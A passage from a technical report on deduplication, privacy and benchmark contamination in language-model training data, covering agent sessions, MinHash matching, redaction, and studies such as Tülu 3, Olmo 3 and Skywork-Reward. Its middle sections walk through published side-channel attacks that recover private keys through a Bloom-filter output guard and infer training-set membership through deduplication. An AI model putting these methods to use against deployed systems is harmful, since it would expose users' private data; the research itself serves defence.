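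These conversations contain a lot of public code. When an agent opens a file, the file's contents go into the log. Viewing, editing and searching files account for 40% of the 28.5 million actions in AgentLogs. Each run starts in a fresh environment, so an agent may read the same files again in the next run.

Code also moves from sessions to the web. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the users' repositories. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user saved. A GitHub crawl would collect this code as ordinary source code, while a session dataset would record it as model output.

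A crawl may even collect the conversations themselves. SpecStory exports them in Markdown, a text format that programmers also use for documentation, and little besides the folder name distinguishes them from other files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports no overlap between its two datasets, but the check compared only repository names, so it would miss a project copied under another name. The same session may also be on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* announced that users could upload raw session files from several coding agents, and it listed building training data as one use.

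### An article inside a long session

Suppose an article has 1,000 distinct shingles, and a user pastes it into a session that has 3,000 others. The containment of the article in the session is 1, but the Jaccard similarity is only 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. With FineWeb's settings of 14 bands of 8 hashes, the probability of a match is:

P = 1 - (1 - 0.25^8)^14 ≈ 0.0002

The program would therefore flag about 0.02% of such pairs, or one in 4,700.

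Two sessions containing the article are even less likely to match each other. If each has 3,000 shingles of its own, they share 1,000 of 7,000 distinct shingles, and the probability of a match is about one in 400,000. If a thousand users pasted the article into sessions like these, the program would flag about one of the almost 500,000 pairs.

Looser settings don't solve the problem. With 14 bands of two hashes, the program would match the article to the session about 60% of the time, but it would also flag 13% of all pairs with a similarity of just 0.1. In a collection of billions of pages, that would produce far too many candidates to check.

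### Comparing turns or passages

A program can instead compare parts of a session. Splitting it into turns takes the least work, because the boundaries already exist. The harbour user's first message was a 900-word article and a 20-word request, so with five-word shingles its similarity to the article is 0.98, and a match is practically certain. But if a user pastes three articles of equal length into one message, the similarity to each is only about a third, and the probability of a match falls to 0.2%. The same happens if a user splits one article evenly across three messages.

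Splitting text into shorter passages handles both cases but needs much more storage. Suppose the program cuts each text into 200-word passages that start every 100 words. A 4,000-word session then has 39 passages and needs 39 signatures instead of one. If each signature has 112 hashes of four bytes, the signatures for ten million such sessions take up 175 GB instead of 4.5 GB. The program also has to split the web pages, and ten billion pages of 1,000 words would have 90 billion passages, with signatures taking up 40 TB instead of 4.5 TB.

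The passages may also start at different points in the two copies. In the worst case, the closest pairs are offset by 50 words. They share 146 of 246 five-word shingles, so each pair has only a 19% chance of matching, though a long article contains several such pairs. Exact hashing would find none of them. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* makes the same point about search systems that split documents into overlapping passages. Splitting at paragraph breaks keeps the passages aligned, unless the breaks disappeared when the user pasted the text. An n-gram index or a suffix array avoids the alignment problem but requires more memory, as described in Section 2.

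If the developer deletes only the article that the program finds in a session, what remains is an SFT example in which the model summarises an article that isn't there, which might teach it to invent content. It is probably better to leave the article in the prompt, exclude it from the loss, and record the overlap so that the developer can keep other copies of the article out of the test data.

### Redaction

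Developers often remove personal details from sessions, while the web copy of the same text still has them. A few replaced words can be enough to hide the match.

A 50-word passage contains 43 runs of eight words. A word in the middle belongs to eight of these runs, so replacing it leaves 35 intact. The original and redacted versions then share 35 of 51 distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.69. A second replacement, far enough from the first, breaks another eight runs. The table shows the effect of more replacements, spaced to break as many runs as possible, and the probability of a match with 14 bands of 8 hashes.

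| Words replaced | Runs left intact | Jaccard similarity | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 35 | 0.69 | 51% |
| 2 | 27 | 0.46 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | Practically zero |

A suffix array with a 50-token minimum could also miss this passage after one replacement.

Coding sessions are especially hard to match to their originals once private details are removed. Trace Commons, a project that collects donated sessions, removes file paths, usernames and secrets on the donor's own computer (*An open commons for code agent traces*). The precaution is sensible, since InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that a security firm found 1,160 secrets in older versions of files, shared settings and agent transcripts in public repositories. But if every tenth word of an error log is a file path, removing the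 paths changes eight of every ten eight-word runs, and the log's similarity to the original falls to 0.11.

Shorter runs are more resistant to redaction. With three-word runs, one replacement lowers the similarity of the 50-word passage only to 0.88, but unrelated texts also match more often. Another solution is to redact both texts in the same way before comparing them. The redaction tool must then run on the web data too, and if it misses a name in one copy, the texts still differ. Redacting both texts can also produce false matches. For example, two patients' appointment letters may become identical once the names and dates are gone.

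### Short prompts

In the sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Such prompts have few or no n-grams. "What is the capital of Australia?" has six words, so it has no eight-word n-grams. A nine-word prompt has two, and changing any word except the first or last changes both.

Short prompts also match by chance. If 3% of a million conversations consisted of the same one-word greeting, they would form about 450 million matching pairs even if no one had copied anything.

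For this reason, a developer may want to treat short prompts separately. The program could normalise them, look for exact matches, and count those matches as repeated requests rather than copying. It could count two whole records as copies only if their answers also match.

### Translations, paraphrases and model-written text

Chatbots produce semantic duplicates on request. If a user pastes the harbour article and asks for a Polish translation, the session contains the article in two languages, but n-gram matching will link only the original to the newspaper's page. If the user then posts the translation on a website, the next crawl may collect it as a new document, even though it is an exact duplicate of the model's answer and a semantic duplicate of the article.

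The developer can find such copies with embeddings, but would need one for each passage of a long session or page. If each embedding is 384 four-byte numbers, those for the 90 billion web passages above would take about 138 TB.

Even exact matches are hard to interpret when the model wrote the text. The model may have reproduced a passage from its training data, as Lee and colleagues' models sometimes did, or someone may have posted the model's answer online. A person and a model can also independently write the same text, such as the usual solution to a beginner's programming exercise.

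If a crawler saved a page before a session took place, the page can't be a copy of an answer from that session. But a page that first appears in a later crawl may still be older than the session, since crawlers miss many pages. The SWE-chat data records whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code, but ordinary web pages rarely have such a record.

### Copies across training stages

The same text can appear in every training dataset even if no single dataset contains duplicates. Suppose the pretraining, midtraining, SFT, preference and reinforcement learning data each contain the harbour article once. Deduplicating each dataset separately would leave all five copies in place. To find them, the developer would also need to compare every pair of datasets, which adds 10 comparisons, or 15 with a held-out set. The pipelines in Sections 3 and 4 mostly deduplicate one stage's data at a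 time.

A program can't rely on the hashes from each stage to find duplicates. The pretraining hash covers a whole page, while the SFT hash covers a prompt and its answer, so the two will differ even if both records contain the same article. Conversations also come in several formats, so the same coding session might exist as a Markdown export and as a raw log with one entry for each message or action. The program should therefore remove timestamps, speaker labels and formatting, then compare the remaining text by turn or passage.

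To make the comparison, the developer also needs to keep an index of the pretraining data after that stage ends, because many sessions arrive later. With a separate Bloom filter for each dataset, the developer could tell which stages had already used a passage, but each check would require several lookups.

After midtraining, the article usually appears only as part of the prompt, so the developer might count two full copies rather than five when estimating memorisation. But all five matter for a test that uses the article.

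### Consent, retention and deletion

Privacy rules limit how much a developer can match user conversations against training data. When users opt out of training, the developer can leave out their conversations, but the same text may also be on a web page. To find and remove that page, the developer would have to keep the user's text, or a fingerprint of it, and compare it with the training data. If the opt-out doesn't allow this, the web copy stays in the training data.

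People whose chatbot conversations appear online may not have meant to publish them. Nolan reports that two Grok users did not know Google had indexed their conversations until journalists contacted them. A developer can exclude the known addresses of chatbots' share pages from a crawl. Finding reposted copies is harder, and the only reliable way may be to compare the crawl with users' sessions, which again requires keeping those sessions.

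Keeping user sessions to compare with later web crawls conflicts with limits on retention. A developer that deletes raw sessions after a few months can't compare them with next year's crawl. EU data protection law, which includes principles of data minimisation and a right to be forgotten, makes it harder to justify keeping sessions in case they are needed later.

Deletion requests also cause a problem if a developer has already removed duplicates. Suppose two users had nearly identical sessions and the developer kept only the first. If the first user asks for deletion, the developer loses the example, even though the second user was willing to contribute it. A developer that keeps a reference to the second session can restore the example from it, provided that session still exists and its user still consents.

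Data is harder to withdraw once it has been published. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* explains that removing a page from Google's results leaves it online and available to other search engines. Richards and colleagues left out repositories that had been deleted or made private by the time they collected the data, but if an owner hides a repository later, people who downloaded the dataset will still have it.

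### What fingerprints reveal

A developer can delete a session's text and keep only its hashes. This hides the wording from someone who has no idea what the session said, but anyone with the hashes can test a guess. If a hashed sentence follows a known template and only the diagnosis is unknown, a program can hash the sentence with each of 10,000 diagnoses almost instantly and find the one that matches. A keyed hash, which combines the text with a secret number, prevents this unless the attacker has the key. But if the developer changes the key, new hashes of the same text no longer match the old ones.

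Hashes of overlapping n-grams reveal more, because an attacker can recover the text one word at a time. An attacker who knows the first seven words of an eight-word run can try every possible eighth word until one produces a stored hash, then move forward one word and repeat.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that a similar attack can work without direct access to the hashes. They built a Bloom filter of 20-token runs to stop a language model from reproducing its training data, then added to the filter 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to servers. The model had not been trained on these keys. The researchers prompted it to produce possible continuations and checked which ones the filter blocked. This let them recover about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. A developer who keeps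 an n-gram index of private sessions should therefore protect it almost as carefully as the sessions themselves.

A fingerprint store can also reveal whether someone else has submitted a text. The same researchers tested a security filter that rejects any image similar to an earlier query from any user. By resubmitting images, they identified all 1,000 that other users had sent, and they did not misidentify any of the 1,000 that other users had not sent. A website for donated conversations would have the same weakness if it told contributors that their conversation was a duplicate.

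### Deduplication as a side channel

Deduplication can leak private information even if the developer never shows anyone its fingerprints, because whether one person's record stays in the data can depend on another person's record. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to find out whether a particular image was in a training set. They added a copy of the image with a wrong label and tested whether the model had learned that label. If the developer deletes every copy of a duplicated image, the mislabeled copy is removed only when the original was also in the training set.

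With this deletion rule, the attack identified 98% of the images in the training set, while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack tested identified 6.3% at the same error rate. If the developer kept one copy of each image, the new attack's detection rate fell to 41%, because the surviving copy was sometimes the attacker's.

Near-duplicate removal made the attack even stronger. The researchers created eight altered versions of the target, each with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target but only 0.81 to the other versions. With a threshold of 0.9, most of the versions survive if the target is absent, but if the target is present, it links them all into one group and only one image remains. This attack identified 90% of the targets, even though the developer kept one image from each group.

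The researchers also designed a version for text. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a medical form but not the diagnosis that one patient entered, and the developer deletes repeated passages of 50 tokens. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker chooses a different pair of unusual phrases and writes 50 texts, each with a different 50-token section of the completed form between the two phrases. If the diagnosis is right, the program deletes the section from all 50 texts, leaving the two phrases next to each other. The attacker then checks which pair the trained model predicts most easily.

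They give no success rate for this version, which would be harder to carry out than the image attack because the attacker needs to know the wording of the form and get hundreds of texts into the training data. User sessions make it easier to get the texts in, since anyone can write to a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. Merging or down-weighting copies might also leak information, because one user's session would still affect the weight of another's.

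Training with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the model, does not prevent this leak, because a single record can affect whether deduplication removes hundreds of others. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider leaving copies in the data much riskier. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) had also concluded that deduplication is still necessary with differential privacy.

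### Private matching between organisations

Sometimes the records to be compared belong to organisations that can't share them, such as hospitals that want to train a model together. In *federated learning*, each participant trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model to a central server. If several participants have the same record, the model trains on it several times, and no participant can see the repetition.

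*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (2024) addresses this with private set intersection, a protocol that identifies shared records without revealing the rest. The participants compare data in pairs, and one member of each pair deletes the copies. They then repeat the process between larger groups until everyone is included. If a participant loses its connection, the others have to run the protocol again.

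Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deduplication-while-Training*, designed a system in which participants can join or leave at any time. It uses two servers, one to help create protected tags and another to compare them. For a record m with hash H(m), it works as follows:

- The participant raises the hash to a random power r and sends H(m)^r to the key server.
- The key server raises this to a secret power k and returns H(m)^(rk).
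- The participant reverses the first step, which leaves the tag H(m)^k.
- The participant sends the tag to the comparison server, which looks for the same tag from others.

The calculations use remainders after division by a large prime, so nobody can feasibly work backwards from a tag to the hash. Two participants with the same record get the same tag, even though they chose different random powers. The comparison server lets one of them train on the record, while the other sets its copy aside and takes over if the first disconnects. A similar arrangement could help with deletion requests, since another user's copy could replace a withdrawn one.

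The comparison server never receives text, but it learns which participants have records in common. If the two servers cooperated, they could create a tag for any text and check who had it, so Wang and colleagues assume different organisations run them. They also assume the participants are honest. A dishonest participant could submit a tag for a guessed record and learn from the server's reply that someone else has it, which is much the same leak that Debenedetti and colleagues found.

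As built, the system finds only exact copies, although the researchers say that developers could substitute a near-duplicate method. User sessions would probably require such a method, but it would also reveal to the server which records are similar but not identical.

| Method | What it protects | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes of records | Wording that nobody can guess | Whether a guessed text is present |
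| Keyed hashes | The same, and guessable text if the key stays secret | Everything a plain hash leaks, to anyone with the key |
| N-gram index | Little, beyond hiding the text from casual view | Long passages, recovered word by word |
| Private set intersection | Records that only one side has | The shared records, including any that one side guessed |
| Blinded tags with two servers | The text, from both servers | Who shares records with whom; guessed records, if the servers cooperate or a participant cheats |

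## Benchmark questions in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers or scoring rules. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions get into training data from web pages that reprint them, older datasets that reuse them, and users who paste them into a chatbot to test it. Developers can usually search for the questions before training, but it is hard to decide how similar a training record must be to count as a copy.

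### Tülu 3's eight-token rule

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe a complete rule for fine-tuning data. Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. The models are old now, but the rule is simple enough to follow by hand:

- The program compares only the users' turns, because developers often replace the answers in a dataset with new ones from a language model.
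- A token in a test question matches a training record if the two texts share a run of eight tokens that includes it.
- The question overlaps with the record if more than 50% of its tokens match that one record.
- A training dataset is contaminated if its records overlap with more than 2% of the questions in any one test.

Suppose a test asks, "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell in total?" The question has 24 tokens if each word counts as one. A user has sent the same problem with 15 loaves instead of 12. The fourth word is different, and the three before it don't count because they aren't part of a shared run of eight. The other 20 words count, so the overlap is 20/24, or 83%, and the program flags the question.

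If the user's version also replaces "loaves" with "rolls" both times, the longest shared stretches are 12 words and six words. Only the first is long enough to contain a run of eight words. The overlap is now exactly 50%, and the program requires more than half, so it misses what is plainly the same problem.

The rule measures a kind of containment, so it works for sessions of any length. A question pasted into the middle of a 4,000-word conversation still matches in full. But the rule can't match a question with fewer than eight tokens, and it misses questions that appear only in the model's answer. That could happen when a user asks for practice problems and the model reproduces some from a benchmark.

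The 2% threshold also lets some copied questions through. On a test with 500 questions, a dataset can overlap with ten of them and still count as clean. Tülu 3 drew its prompts from 21 datasets. In the worst case, each would have overlapped with a different 2% of a test, for a total of 42%.

The team dropped every dataset that was contaminated with a test reserved for the final evaluation. When a dataset was contaminated only with tests used during development, they dropped it if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching records. The table shows what they removed from four datasets they kept.

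| Dataset | Overlapping test | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths problems | MATH, a test of competition maths | 11.3% |
| WildChat, conversations with GPT-4 | Safety tests | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix, a safety dataset | Safety tests | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak, a safety dataset | Safety tests | 0.7% |

When the team left WildChat's real conversations out of the fine-tuning data, the smaller model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The GPT-4 subset has about 241,000 prompts, so 5.4% is roughly 13,000. Many of these are probably jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. Users copy jailbreaks from one another, and test makers collect them. A long jailbreak with a new request at the end would also match, since most of its tokens stay the same.

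Lambert and colleagues also tried matching whole texts and comparing embeddings. Embeddings can find paraphrases in principle, but the team had trouble telling paraphrases from texts that were merely similar in kind. N-grams gave the most useful results and caught maths problems in which only the numbers differed. Several rounds of cleaning lowered average scores slightly.

### Whole test sets in Olmo 3's data

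For *Olmo 3*, the same institute checked the midtraining data against all parts of every benchmark, including the questions published for training, because some of the team's development tests also use those questions to get a larger sample and less noise.

Much of the contamination came from well-known existing datasets such as Flan and Nemotron. Flan contains training examples made by inserting the parts of benchmark questions into templates. The team found many of these examples, often covering a complete validation or test set. This can mislead developers about a model's progress. For example, the official test questions for DROP, a reading benchmark, are secret, so developers measure progress on its validation questions, which Flan can include.

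To measure the effect, the team ran midtraining twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the contaminated records and once without. Scores on DROP, on the reading test SQuAD and on the maths test Minerva were substantially lower after cleaning. The filter had removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples along with the test material, so the second model also had less training on that kind of question. The lower scores therefore don't prove that the first model had memorised the answers.

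Other scores hardly changed. With or without contamination, the model solved almost none of the programming problems in DeepSeek LeetCode and scored close to the maximum on a multiple-choice version of SQuAD. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the model trained on the cleaned data did better, even though all of GSM8K had leaked into the original data. Marin's developers had seen the same result with their own open model and attributed it to formatting, because the leaked copies were laid out differently from the test. If they are right, leaked questions can lower a score by teaching the model to answer in the wrong format.

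### Requiring a shared name or title

Two unrelated writing prompts can share a lot of standard phrasing, so Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) required more than shared wording to count a prompt as a match. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, they compared 12,999 reinforcement learning prompts with five benchmarks. The prompts covered writing, instruction following and practical decisions.

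Their program removes a prompt that is identical to a test prompt after normalisation. It also removes a prompt that passes an n-gram threshold, which varies by benchmark, and shares something specific with the test prompt. That can be a quoted title, a name, a report, a source document or a long reference passage. The rule removed only 27 prompts, or 0.2%. All came from a collection of writing tasks and matched two creative and general writing benchmarks.

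This rule makes sense for essays and stories but would work badly for maths. The baker problem contains no title or name, so the program would keep every version of it except an exact copy. Developers should also run the check before they replace names in user sessions with placeholders, because the replacement removes the detail that would have confirmed a match.

### Test questions in other words

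None of these rules can find a completely reworded question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looked for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose data is public. The researchers embedded a 1% sample of the base model's training data and all the fine-tuning data for Instruct, the chat version. For each programming question, they examined the 100 training texts with the most similar embeddings and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify candidate pairs as duplicates or not. For the logic puzzles, they looked for exact copies among the ten closest texts.

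| Test | Questions | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces, competitive programming | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 77.5% |
| MBPP, basic Python tasks | 257 | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles on a grid | 1,000 | Exact copies of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | None |

The CodeForces figure, which the paper's abstract rounds to 78%, depends heavily on how many candidate texts the judge checks for each problem. It drops to 28.4% when the judge checks only the closest one. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, and its errors were independent, checking a hundred candidates per problem would make 63% of the problems with no duplicate appear to have one. The duplicate label is also broad, since it includes training texts that contain only part of a problem. On the other hand, the researchers searched just 1% of the base model's data,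 so they must have missed many real duplicates.

The ZebraLogic result is clearer because the Instruct model's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of the puzzles, even though Olmo's developers use ZebraLogic as one of their own tests. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think training directly on the puzzles probably caused the increase. Confirming this would require a training run without the copies.

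The researchers then measured how duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on duplicates of half of a test's questions, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. Ranges in the table cover several ways of making the duplicates.

| Test | Half | No fine-tuning | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
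| MuSR | Trained on | 66.0 | 87.9 | 85.7 to 87.5 |
| MuSR | Not trained on | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0 to 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Trained on | 36.9 | 48.4 | 28.0 to 39.2 |
| ZebraLogic | Not trained on | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4 to 36.8 |
| MBPP | Trained on | 46.4 | 63.0 | 55.1 |
| MBPP | Not trained on | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 |

(The starting score is for the whole test.)

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on mysteries it had never seen, so it had learned to solve puzzles of this type and wasn't recalling individual answers. But its score on TrueDetective, another test made of detective stories, hardly changed. The paper calls this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on a benchmark without improving at the skill it is supposed to measure. The MBPP result fits that description less well, because training on MBPP's semantic duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, a different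 programming test, from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks like a real improvement.

A developer's data would normally contain a much smaller share of duplicates. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of 125 MuSR mysteries. The model scored 66.4 on those mysteries and 54.4 on the other 125, compared with 50.0 on the whole test for a model trained on clean data. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 12 points, but its table implies 16.) With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 65.6, 52.0 and 53.6, so the gain on duplicated questions remained but the gain on the others disappeared. The number of duplicates was also high for MuSR. The researchers based it on how often tasks recur from MBPP, a set of simple and widespread programming exercises, whereas Olmo's data contained no MuSR duplicates.

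Developers sometimes create this kind of overlap on purpose. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write 29,980 new instructions covering IFEval's 25 types of constraint. When they left these and their other AI-written tasks out of training, the smaller model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. An eight-token filter would not flag the new instructions, because their wording is new. But the team reserved a second test, IFEval-OOD, for the final evaluation, which is a better safeguard here than any filter.

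### Skywork-Reward: fewer copies, higher scores

Benchmark questions also get into the training data for reward models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. By October 2024, the larger model topped the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 prompts from one source, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the test.

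The overlap probably arose without anyone copying the test. To make a dataset like Magpie Ultra, researchers give a chat model the opening of a conversation with the user's message missing, and the model generates one. The maintainers suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated Magpie Ultra's prompts, had trained on some of the prompts in RewardBench. RewardBench takes prompts from older tests, which took some of theirs from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. A prompt could therefore have gone from Alpaca into RewardBench, and separately through Llama into the Skywork data.

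The maintainers supplied a script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 tokens. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other widely used preference datasets, then removed the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra.

| Dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
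| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the flagged training prompts, but the number of test prompts with a match fell by only 32%, to 460. There had been about eight flagged training prompts for every matched test prompt, and afterwards there was about one, so the cleaning mostly removed repeats. Some of the remaining matches may just be common phrases, since seven tokens is a short run.

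The researchers retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs, and the average scores went up.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, after | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, before | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, after | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The larger model gained slightly on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard, although the paper's text reports gains in every category except Chat. The results were nearly the same when the researchers removed every remaining pair with a matching prompt.

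This experiment doesn't show that overlap with a test is harmless. RewardBench tests the choice between two answers, but the script compared only the prompts. The answers in Magpie Ultra came from Llama, and another reward model ranked them, so the Skywork models had probably seen the test's prompts without the answers they would have to compare. The experiment didn't test the effect of training on the test's own answer pairs and labels, which could easily be different.

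The reason the scores rose is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with the ones RewardBench measures, but they saw no obvious difference when they inspected the prompts, and they left the answers for later work. The rise may also be noise, since the averages moved by about half a point while single categories moved by up to two points, some of them downwards, and the paper reports only one result for each model. The case does show that the number of flagged prompts is not a reliable measure of how inflated a score is.

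A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its questions. The Skywork team used RewardBench to compare eight loss functions. Their later models, trained on more carefully selected pairs, scored 96.8 and 95.5, a gain four or five times as large as the one from decontamination. The team held these models back for further testing and wrote that they did not know whether the scores reflected overfitting. Searching the training data for copied text would not settle that question, but a new test, such as RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, might.

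### Faulty rewards that seemed to work

Leaked questions can distort research on training methods as well as the scores of finished models. In 2025, several studies reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at maths through reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Llama models. Taken at face value, the results meant that reinforcement learning hardly needed correct answers to improve a model's maths.

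In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

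Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, even though the missing text often contained what the question was asking. It could not complete questions from the newest tests. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its pretraining data. Anyone who can run the model can repeat the check without access to that data.

The researchers then needed a test that could not have leaked, so they generated random arithmetic expressions with between one and 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, and a model that gets credit only for an exact answer would almost never receive any. They therefore used a graded reward, where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

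r = 1 - 0.5 × min(|a - b|, 1) - 0.5 × min(|a - b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99.9 receives a reward of about 0.95 and an answer of 99 receives about 0.5. With these rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. When the researchers inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

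They also explain how a random reward could lead a model to produce a memorised answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far each update can move a token's probability, in this example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it up and down about equally. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so on balance the token's probability rises. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens even more likely, and on a leaked question those tokens often form the right answer.

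The leak is well established, but the paper's evidence that it explains the whole effect is less convincing. An earlier explanation was that random rewards encourage Qwen's existing tendency to reason in computer code. Qwen's base models did much worse when the researchers put the questions in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could get without that format, which is a problem with the baseline, not the data. The arithmetic test is clean, but it also differs from MATH-500 in having no word problems and using a different kind of reward. Newly written problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better control.

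*Olmo 3* cites these results as a reason to study reinforcement learning on a model with public training data. For a set of research models called RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and removed any prompts that overlapped with the pretraining or midtraining data. This reverses the usual comparison, because it keeps what the model already knows from affecting the experiment. Only a team with access to all the earlier data can do this filtering. Even so, the filtering for RL-Zero did not keep the ZebraLogic copies out of another of the project's reinforcement learning datasets.

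### Detecting a leak after training

Outsiders can usually examine only the finished model. Most methods for detecting leaked text check whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. These methods suit pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores given to its own answers.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested how well detectors can identify the questions a model saw during reinforcement learning. They trained on half of the questions from two maths tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and kept the other half clean. For two kinds of logic puzzle, they trained on an existing set and generated new puzzles as the clean ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a leaked question above a clean one,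 so guessing scores 0.5. Five existing methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.59 across two models.

The researchers' own method, Self-Critique, prompts the model to answer a question and then to give a different solution. It records the model's uncertainty about each next token. If uncertainty rises and falls in much the same places in both answers, the model is probably stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. The method averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other.

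A score of 0.70 is better than guessing, but it means the detector ranks a clean question above a leaked one 30% of the time. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so a score of about 0.7 on one of them has a standard error of roughly 0.09. In another experiment, with GSM8K, the method worked better on questions with weaker signs of having also leaked in pretraining. The method might support a suspicion about a whole benchmark, but it can't show that a developer trained on a particular question.

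### Canary strings and secret tests

Commercial developers describe their filters in less detail than these open projects. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies the model) and reports from OpenAI and the Olmo team as evidence that developers make good-faith efforts to remove word-for-word copies. The public dispute has been about a simpler technique, the canary string.

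A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and drop every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, popularised the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks include the same string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably reproduce the BIG-bench string, and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

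A model that can reproduce the string has trained on pages containing it, but not necessarily on any test questions, because people also quote the string in blog posts about testing AI. According to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company searches for test contents instead of the string. The stated reason is that this catches a benchmark question whether or not the string is next to it.

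Critics object that a developer can search only for the questions it has. Filtering for the string would also remove benchmarks the developer has never heard of, and pages where people discuss test questions or post a model's attempts at them. The second post recommends filtering for both the string and the questions, which seems right for web pages, since searching for one fixed string takes almost no compute. The string is nearly useless in user sessions, because a person who copies a question out of a benchmark file is unlikely to copy the string as well. The developer therefore has to search those sessions for the text of the questions.

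Neither method protects a secret test, because the developer has no text to search for and the tester may not want to publish a string. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it calls a double-blind evaluation, in which outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographically protected environment. The partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmark developer MLCommons. The aim is to prevent anyone from using the questions to improve a model before it is tested. Without such an arrangement, a tester who types secret questions into an ordinary chatbot creates a user session containing them, and the developer may train its next model on that session if the account's settings allow it.

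## Test sets drawn from user conversations

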